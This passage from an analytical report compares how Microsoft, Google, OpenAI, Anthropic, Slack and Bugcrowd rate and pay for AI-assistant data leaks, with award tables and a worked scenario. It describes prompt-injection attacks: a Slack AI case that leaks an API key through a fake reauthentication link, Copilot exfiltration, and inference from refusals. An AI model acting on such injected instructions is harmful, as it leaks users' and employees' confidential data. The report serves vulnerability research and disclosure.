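Logue reported the full attack on August 15, 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, but confirmed it on September 8 after Logue sent more material, including videos. By September 26, Microsoft had removed clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, which fixed the flaw. It paid Logue nothing because its bounty programs did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot.

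Less than three months later, Microsoft closed much of this gap. It announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) that all its online services would be in scope by default, including new ones from the day of their release, and that it would pay awards for critical flaws. The Standard Award Policy, which sets baseline awards where no specialized program pays more, now covers important flaws too.

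Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* set the standard award at $5,000 for a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one, or a tenth of that if the report is incomplete. The flaw must affect a Microsoft-owned domain or cloud service and have one of four effects, including information disclosure. Microsoft does not name inferential disclosure in the guidelines but refers researchers to the AI severity classification, so an inferential finding probably qualifies.

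Microsoft 365 Copilot does not seem to have had a dedicated bounty program since March 18. As of July 2026, Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* listed only one Copilot program, for the consumer version. Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, revised on October 22, covers Outlook, Teams, Exchange and SharePoint but does not list Copilot and has no category for inferential findings. Microsoft says it added an AI award category in 2025 to a separate program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, two other families of business software.

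Microsoft can pay more for a leak of company email if it does not involve the assistant. A complete report of a critical disclosure flaw in Exchange Online, which stores the mail, earns $12,000. The standard award for an equally severe flaw in Copilot that exposes the same mail is $5,000. ReLeak's code flaw, which Microsoft rated critical, would also earn $5,000, but Cato reported it when no enterprise Copilot program was open.

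Logue's attack needed a click, so today it would probably be rated important and earn $2,500. But the new policy does not apply to old reports, because Microsoft's terms rule out payment for flaws reported before the product joined a program.

### What an office finding could earn

The table combines these amounts with the highest rating Microsoft allows for each type of inference. The last column applies only if inferential findings qualify for the standard award.

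| Type of finding | Highest rating | Consumer program | Enterprise program, February–March 2026 | Enterprise Copilot now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | Critical | $8,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Input extraction, attribute inference, training data reconstruction | Important | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| Membership inference, property inference | Moderate | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Even the $8,000 award for model stealing may be hard to claim. The consumer program excludes vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft tells researchers to report to OpenAI. Someone who copied an OpenAI model by querying Copilot might therefore have to seek a reward from OpenAI. The exclusion would not apply to Microsoft's own models.

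The lack of payment for membership inference matters most to companies. Suppose a researcher shows that any employee can use Copilot to find out whether the human resources department has received a particular complaint. If Microsoft rates this as membership inference, it pays the researcher nothing. The researcher would do better to present the finding as input extraction or a failure of access control, if the facts support that.

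A researcher who thinks Microsoft chose the wrong severity or award can ask for one re-review within 30 days. Microsoft's second decision is final.

### Complete and incomplete reports

The award also depends on how well a researcher documents the flaw. Until October 2026, Microsoft sorted reports into three quality levels. According to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw, but no reliable demonstration. A medium-quality report included a reliable demonstration, and a high-quality report also explained the cause correctly and in detail. Microsoft classifies reports submitted since October 20 only as complete or incomplete.

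The table shows what each quality level earned for inferential disclosure in the consumer program in May 2026.

| Severity | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $8,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Important | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Moderate | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |

Both the Microsoft 365 program and the Standard Award Policy now pay a tenth of the full award for an incomplete report. If Microsoft applies the same ratio to these amounts, an incomplete report on an important flaw would earn $400, about a third of what a low-quality report used to earn. Microsoft says it pays more for good reports because they demonstrate measurable impact and lead to faster fixes. That is reasonable for most software flaws, where an engineer can run the researcher's code and see whether it works.

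Inferential attacks often fail even when the flaw is real. In its weakest result, the Interrogation Attack found 26% of indexed documents at a 1% false positive rate. An engineer testing it on one indexed document would see it fail about three times out of four. With ten indexed documents, the chance of no hits falls to about 5% (0.74¹⁰), if the results are independent. A researcher reporting such an attack should therefore supply a set of test documents and the expected number of hits.

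False positives take more work to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a researcher needs to test about 300 absent documents with no false positives. At 30 questions per document, that is 9,000 questions. In December 2024, the consumer program's rules prohibited automated testing that generated significant traffic, without defining "significant". A careful researcher might well have asked Microsoft's permission before running a test of that size.

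Under its old definitions, Microsoft asked for a demonstration that worked "reliably within a reasonable period of time". The example report on the same page concerns a flaw in Windows, and the page gives no example of a statistical finding. The security news site SecurityWeek reports that in Microsoft's program for .NET, its software development platform, a complete report must include a fully functional exploit. If Microsoft applied the same test to Copilot, it would still have to decide how often an inference must be right to count as fully functional.

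### From $15,000 to $30,000 to $8,000

When it launched in October 2023, Microsoft's AI bug bounty program covered Bing's AI features and paid between $2,000 and $15,000. According to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*, a high-quality report on a critical flaw could earn the maximum in any of the three AI categories, which were inferential information disclosure, inference manipulation and model manipulation.

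Microsoft raised the awards on November 19, 2024. The December version of the program page listed awards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws and $12,000 for important ones in all three categories. A low-quality report on a critical inferential flaw was worth $12,000, more than the best report earned in May 2026. The maximum for important flaws, which include input extraction, has since fallen by two-thirds.

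The page's revision history does not show exactly when Microsoft made the cut. There are three likely dates, all in 2025:

- January 21, when Microsoft added new vulnerability types to the award table
- February 6, when it began paying for moderate flaws
- May 16, when it "updated" the table

The wording of the May entry fits best, because it concerns only the award table. Microsoft had described the November 2024 change as an increase, so the neutral word "updated" could mean that some amounts went down. January is also plausible, because the awards for inferential disclosure now match those for cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw. Microsoft may have set them at the same level when it added conventional flaws to the table.

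Microsoft does not appear to have given a reason for the reductions. Its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, published in February 2025, announced awards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws but did not mention them, and neither did its August 2025 review of its bounty programs. ITPro's *Microsoft is increasing payouts for its Copilot bug bounty program* reported the February changes as an increase. That was true for moderate flaws, including membership inference, which had previously earned nothing.

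The $30,000 maximum may have been temporary. On the day Microsoft raised the Copilot awards, it also raised some awards in its Microsoft 365 program for the first Zero Day Quest, and it described the Microsoft 365 increase as temporary. This would explain only part of the cut, because ending a temporary increase would have returned the Copilot maximum to $15,000.

Awards for inference manipulation fell by the same amount, so the cut was not specific to inferential findings. Microsoft removed model manipulation from the table in September 2025. It still advertises awards of up to $30,000 under the program, but only for conventional flaws such as code injection.

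### Exclusions that affect inferential findings

Both Copilot programs exclude attacks that reveal the system prompt. A researcher who extracts a rule such as "never mention Halden" should therefore use it to obtain private information from someone else's data, and report that result instead.

Both also exclude prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, such as tricking Copilot into summarizing one's own mailbox in a forbidden style. This exclusion should not apply when a colleague learns about the director's meetings, because that harms the director.

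Researchers will find it harder to plan around the exclusion for flaw patterns that already have "broad mitigations" under investigation. The Microsoft 365 program lists examples, but none concern AI, and the Copilot programs list none. A researcher might spend weeks measuring leaks through response times, then learn that Microsoft was already working on that whole group of flaws. Publishing a list of the excluded patterns would help, but it would also show attackers which weaknesses remain open.

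Other exclusions affect typical office cases:

- Customer settings: Microsoft does not pay for flaws that result from a user's configuration. This probably rules out inferences from over-shared files.
- Custom agents: the enterprise program excluded insecure agents that users had built. The human resources help desk with access to all the department's files, one of the most realistic targets for membership inference, would probably have fallen under this rule.
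- Documentation fixes: if Microsoft responds to a leak only by warning customers about it, the researcher receives nothing.
- Known vulnerabilities: Microsoft excludes flaws already known to the security community. It is unclear whether this covers the first use of a published attack, such as the Interrogation Attack, on Copilot.

The Microsoft 365 program also excludes flaws that only confirm whether a user or tenant exists. Microsoft's online services classification can rate such leaks as important, so a high rating does not guarantee payment.

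### Whether the awards are too low

There are good reasons to pay less for an inferential finding than for code injection. Injected code can give an attacker control of a service, while an inference may only make the attacker more or less sure that something is true. The harm from an inference also depends on what the attacker already suspects. Microsoft prohibits testing on other people's data, so a researcher usually has only an invented mailbox, which can't show what a real attacker would suspect.

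*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that many AI vulnerabilities exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Some inferential leaks can't be fixed completely unless the assistant stops acting on the information it has. Microsoft would get less protection for its money from a report of such a leak.

High awards could also attract weak reports. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes how the software project Curl closed its bounty program after receiving dozens of reports that showed no real vulnerability. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question 50 times and find a pattern in the answers, but an engineer may need days to show that the pattern is a coincidence. But low awards for incomplete reports already discourage such reports without reducing what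 a careful researcher can earn.

One argument for higher awards is that researchers may earn more by looking for other kinds of flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* counts 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026 and just over $20 million in awards, an average of about $7,900 per report. A few very large payments, including one of $200,000, raise that average. Even so, the most that Microsoft lists for inferring confidential content is about half that average, and the measurements needed to demonstrate the inference can take longer than finding an ordinary web flaw.

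Microsoft's confidentiality rules also make the bounty less attractive to academics, who did much of the published work on membership inference. A researcher who wants the bounty can't describe a flaw in a paper submitted for review until Microsoft has fixed it. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix also forfeits the award. For a university team, a delay in publication could easily matter more than $4,000, especially if a complete fix is impossible.

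Microsoft does not publish how many inferential reports it receives or pays for, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers the awards deter. Weak incentives could explain the lack of public tests of membership inference on commercial office assistants, but researchers may also find it easier to build their own test systems.

Low awards are easiest to justify for membership inference across thousands of guesses, where most hits may be false. They are much harder to justify when an attacker can reliably recover another company's confidential question to Copilot. In Microsoft's enterprise program, the main limit on awards was the severity table, which rates input extraction as "important" at most. The program paid the same for direct and inferential disclosure of equal severity. If Microsoft allowed a "critical" rating when the data belongs to another company, the maximum award would double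 to $8,000 in the consumer program and to $5,000 under the standard policy, without changing what it pays at each severity level.

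## How Google, OpenAI and other vendors classify and reward such findings

Most AI vendors do not mention inference in their bounty rules, so a researcher who finds such a leak has to report it under a broader category, such as data exfiltration. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* examined 264 companies in 2025. Only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and only five named inference attacks. Four of those five accepted reports of these attacks and one excluded them.

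Vendors agreed more about harms with familiar names. Nine policies covered unauthorized access to data, and none excluded it. Nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens the vendor's intellectual property.

The vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws would also apply to many genuine inferential findings. Eight policies excluded flaws for lack of demonstrated impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problem was not reproducible. Meta, for instance, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". An assistant that omits the finance director's two o'clock slot when it offers meeting times is behaving as expected, and it may not omit the slot every time.

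### Google's data exfiltration category

Google launched a separate bounty program for its AI products in October 2025. Its program for abuse risks previously covered these products, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google added that such features often need protection against misuse at scale and that disabling them is often the wrong answer. This description fits many inferential leaks, since few companies would give up a scheduling assistant because its replies reveal something about a calendar.

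Google's new program sorts flaws into eight categories according to what an attack achieves. The closest to an inferential leak is sensitive data exfiltration, which SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes as leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. Google pays up to $15,000 for this in its "flagship" and "standard" products and up to $10,000 in others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists Gmail, Drive and Calendar among the flagship products. The $15,000 maximum, before any bonus, is nearly four times what Microsoft's consumer program pays for inferring confidential content.

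It is unclear whether an inference counts as exfiltration. "Leaking sensitive information" could include a merger that an outsider has deduced, but "exfiltration" suggests that the data itself has moved. There is a good case for calling the coffee-cup attack exfiltration, because the attacker's instructions send a yes/no fact out of the company without the director's approval. The case is weaker for the colleague's request for meeting slots, because the director authorized the assistant to handle scheduling and it sent only an ordinary reply.

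Press accounts disagree about whether Google's program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that it doesn't, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered. This is probably because Google pays based on what an injection achieves. An injection that sends out a user's email would then count as exfiltration, while one that only makes Gemini write something offensive would be a content issue, which Google wants users to report through the product.

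Google's treatment of training data is stricter than Microsoft's in one respect. The criteria for Google's earlier program accepted training data extraction only if the attacker reconstructed text word for word and the text contained sensitive, non-public information (Google, 2023). Google added that this was "also called membership inference", which Microsoft treats as a separate type. If a manager already has a copy of a complaint and proves that a model was trained on it, the finding fits Google's label of membership inference but not its definition, because the manager hasn't reconstructed any text.

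Google's earlier criteria were more generous about system prompts than Microsoft's current ones. Google accepted prompt extraction if the prompt contained sensitive information, so extracting an administrator's instruction to "never mention Halden" might have qualified. SecurityWeek's summary of Google's 2025 program mentions neither training data extraction nor prompt extraction, so it is unclear whether these criteria still apply.

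Google requires researchers to verify their findings and explain a clear threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A single panel then considers both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the highest amount possible. Researchers therefore risk less by putting an inferential finding in the wrong category.

### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI has two public bounty programs. Its security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities and pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the newer safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. The safety bounty includes Connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside systems such as email and file storage.

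OpenAI (2026) announced the safety bounty on March 25. The category closest to the Copilot email attacks covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

This rule is clear and makes sense for an attack that either delivers the data or fails. It works less well for inferences, whose value also depends on how often the signal appears when the suspected fact is false. The table shows three hypothetical injections that make an agent send a signal if the mailbox mentions a merger. In each case, the attacker initially estimates a 10% chance that the suspected fact is true.

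| Signal when there is a merger | Signal when there is none | Attacker's estimate after a signal | Meets the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 45% | 18% | Yes |
| 50% | 1% | 85% | Yes |
| 40% | 0.1% | 98% | No |

Only the most informative attack fails, but a researcher could get around this by counting two attempts as one attack. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the false positive rate would still be only about 0.2%.

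Many inferential attacks, such as SNOOP, don't involve hijacking. OpenAI accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the researcher shows "plausible and material harm". It also considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

It would be easy to argue that leaking a merger or diagnosis is harmful, but some leaks have no specific fix. A provider can fix a shared cache by splitting it up, but an assistant that handles a meeting request differently because of another calendar entry may be doing what its user wants.

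OpenAI refers reports of access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security bounty. That is the better program for a researcher who can show that the assistant used a file the user had no right to open.

### Anthropic's line between code and responses

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 7, 2026 cover flaws in its infrastructure and code and exclude "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. The rules do not mention inferential disclosure or connectors to mail and files, so whether a leak qualifies would depend on its cause.

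Suppose Claude answers an employee's questions from a company's files, and it refuses more questions about mergers when a merger file exists. If the search code fetched a file that the employee can't open, the flaw is in the code. If the employee was allowed to use a shared assistant with access to the file, and only the wording of its replies revealed the merger, Anthropic could treat the leak as an issue with model responses.

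The replies look the same in both cases, but a researcher can tell the cases apart in a test company by asking the same questions from an account without permission to read the file, first with the file present and then without it. If the assistant is supposed to use only that account's permissions, a consistent difference in its replies is strong evidence that the permission check failed.

Anthropic requires reproducible steps and a working proof of concept. It may close theoretical reports written by AI, which are a common problem for bounty programs. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate open-source program because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. A statistical report of hundreds of chatbot replies and a percentage could easily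 be mistaken for one of these submissions, so it should start with a short test that a reviewer can repeat.

Anthropic also excludes "compromises involving an insider" without defining "insider". The term might cover only Anthropic's own staff, or also a customer's employee who questions their employer's assistant. The second reading would exclude most leaks between colleagues. Anthropic's testing rules also prohibit attacking other people's accounts and using tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", which could limit the repeated questions that an inferential test needs.

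Anthropic's public rules contain no reward table, but they offer $100, at the company's discretion, for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation. Microsoft pays nothing for such reports. This difference could matter for leaks that a vendor can describe but not fully fix.

Anthropic has a second program for model safety, which researchers must apply to join. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and report technical vulnerabilities elsewhere. Both programs could reject an inferential leak if the safety team considers it a technical flaw and the other team considers it a model response. Anthropic also invites researchers outside the program to email it about safety issues.

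### Slack's first response to a data leak

In August 2024, Salesforce's Slack initially rejected a report of a direct leak through its AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an employee who had saved an API key, a password used by programs, in a private channel. An attacker posted instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and replied with a fake error message and a link to "reauthenticate". The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker.

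PromptArmor reported the attack on August 14 and sent videos and screenshots the next day. On August 19, Slack called the evidence insufficient. It had concluded from a reference in the first video that the requested information was in a public channel. Every member of a workspace can search its public channels, which Slack described as "intended behavior". But the attack worked even if the key was private, as long as the attacker's instructions were in a public channel.

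Salesforce later investigated and said it had fixed the problem, according to TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more*. Slack's reviewers had initially missed a leak in which the stolen key appeared in full in a link. They would find it even easier to dismiss an inferential leak, in which every reply looks normal and only the pattern across replies reveals anything. Researchers reporting such a leak should therefore show the replies with and without the private message side by side.

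Slack's bounty rules of March 11, 2026 have no category for AI or inference, but they do cover the disclosure of personal information and ways around the permission system. The severity scale, which comes from Salesforce, rates "unauthorized access to data by internal users" as high and serious exposure of customer data as critical.

Slack's rules make statistical testing laborious. They allow manual testing with test accounts but exclude "scripting or other automation" of functions that work as intended. The earlier estimate for a membership test was 9,000 questions, which would take 150 hours to enter by hand at one question a minute.

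Another of Slack's rules suits inferential findings much better. Slack tells researchers not to extract data and says it will consider a flaw's possible impact when it sets the reward. A researcher never needs to extract the protected file to report an inference.

Two of Slack's exclusions could lead it to reject reports of inferential disclosure. Slack doesn't pay for reports that use brute force to find out which usernames or email addresses exist, and a reviewer might consider testing which employees appear in a file to be similar. It also treats some delayed permission changes as working as designed. If an administrator reduces an employee's access, the old permissions can remain in effect until the employee logs out, so Slack might reject a report that its assistant kept revealing facts from a channel during that time.

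Rewards are at Salesforce's discretion. Slack also requires researchers to get its approval before describing a submission publicly, even in a research paper. This could deter academics, as Microsoft's confidentiality rules do.

### Bugcrowd's public ratings

Bugcrowd runs bounty programs for other companies, including OpenAI's safety bounty. It publishes a taxonomy that gives common types of flaw a suggested priority, from P1 for the most serious to P5. Bugcrowd added entries for language models in December 2023 and describes them in *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing*.

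Bugcrowd expected data leaks to become common in language models, but it placed them under an existing category, "Disclosure of Secrets", instead of giving them a separate entry. The category naturally fits an assistant that prints a password. It is unclear from the name alone whether it also covers a fact that someone has worked out from an assistant's refusals.

The entry for excessive agency may be more useful for workplace assistants. It covers a model with more permissions or autonomy than intended, which lets an attacker manipulate it into revealing sensitive data. Bugcrowd rated this P2. A human resources help desk that can search every personnel file could fit if the department did not intend it to have that much access.

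Companies that use Bugcrowd can also set their own conditions, as OpenAI does with its 50% threshold, so a researcher can't tell from the taxonomy whether a particular company will accept a finding.

### The rules side by side

The second column gives the date on which each set of rules was current. Google's amounts are those at the program's launch.

| Program | Rules as of | Closest category | What a report must show | Relevant exclusions | Payment |
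|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI program | October 2025 | Sensitive data exfiltration | A verified finding and a clear threat | Content issues | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | June 14, 2026 | Prompt injection and data exfiltration | 50% reproducibility for injections; plausible and material harm for other agent actions | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic public bounty | June 13, 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure or code | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | Model responses; compromises involving an insider | No published table |
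| Slack | April 5, 2026 | Disclosure of personal information; authorization bypass | A working proof of concept, except for critical flaws | Username enumeration; automation of intended functions | At Salesforce's discretion |
| Bugcrowd taxonomy | December 2023 | Disclosure of Secrets; excessive agency | Set by each company | Set by each company | Set by each company |

### One report under each set of rules

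Suppose a contractor at the finance director's company can ask the company's assistant questions but can't open a confidential personnel file on employees under investigation. From the assistant's refusals, the contractor concludes with 95% confidence that a particular employee is named in the file, without seeing any of it. The assessments below are interpretations of the vendors' published rules, and a vendor's reviewers could decide differently.

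The contractor should not submit the real case as evidence. Slack requires test accounts, and Anthropic prohibits attacks on the confidentiality of other people's accounts. The contractor would have to recreate the situation in an invented company, which affects the meaning of the 95% figure. Suppose half of the invented employees are in the file, and the assistant refuses 90% of questions about them but only 5% of questions about the others. After one refusal:

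P(in the file | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

In a real department where one employee in 50 is under investigation, the same refusal would imply only a 27% chance that the employee asked about is one of them. The assistant would have to refuse three separate questions before that chance exceeded 95%. The report should state both refusal rates so that a reviewer can apply them to any company.

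The contractor has a strong case if the assistant was supposed to search with the contractor's own permissions, because the pattern of refusals is then evidence that access control failed. OpenAI would probably handle the report under its security bounty. Anthropic would probably handle it under its rules for code, unless Anthropic considers the contractor an insider. The finding would fit Slack's category of authorization bypass, and Slack could rate it high. Google's panel could consider both of its reward tables.

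How a vendor would classify and reward the finding is less certain if the assistant was allowed to read the file because the human resources department gave a shared help desk access to it. In that case, the software followed its settings, and the leak came only from how the model replied.

- **Google** could still accept the report as a leak of sensitive information without the user's approval, worth up to $15,000. Its 2023 rule on training data would not help, because the assistant retrieved the file when it answered.
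- **OpenAI** would have no hijacked agent to consider, so the contractor would have to argue for a case-by-case award. The harm to the employee is plausible, and there is a discrete fix, which is to refuse every question about investigations.
- **Anthropic** would probably exclude the finding as an issue with model responses.
- **Slack** might accept it as disclosure of personal information, which it defines as data that could identify a person. But the contractor already knew the employee's name and learned only a fact about them, so a strict reviewer could say that no identifying data leaked. Salesforce also refers flaws in a customer's own configuration of its platform to that customer.
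- **A company using Bugcrowd's taxonomy** could rate it P2 if the help desk had more access than intended. If the access was intentional, "Disclosure of Secrets" would be the closest entry, and the company would have to decide whether a 95% inference discloses anything.

Microsoft's rules similarly allow such a finding to be classified as either input extraction, which pays up to $2,500, or membership inference, which pays nothing, although the harm to the employee would be the same.
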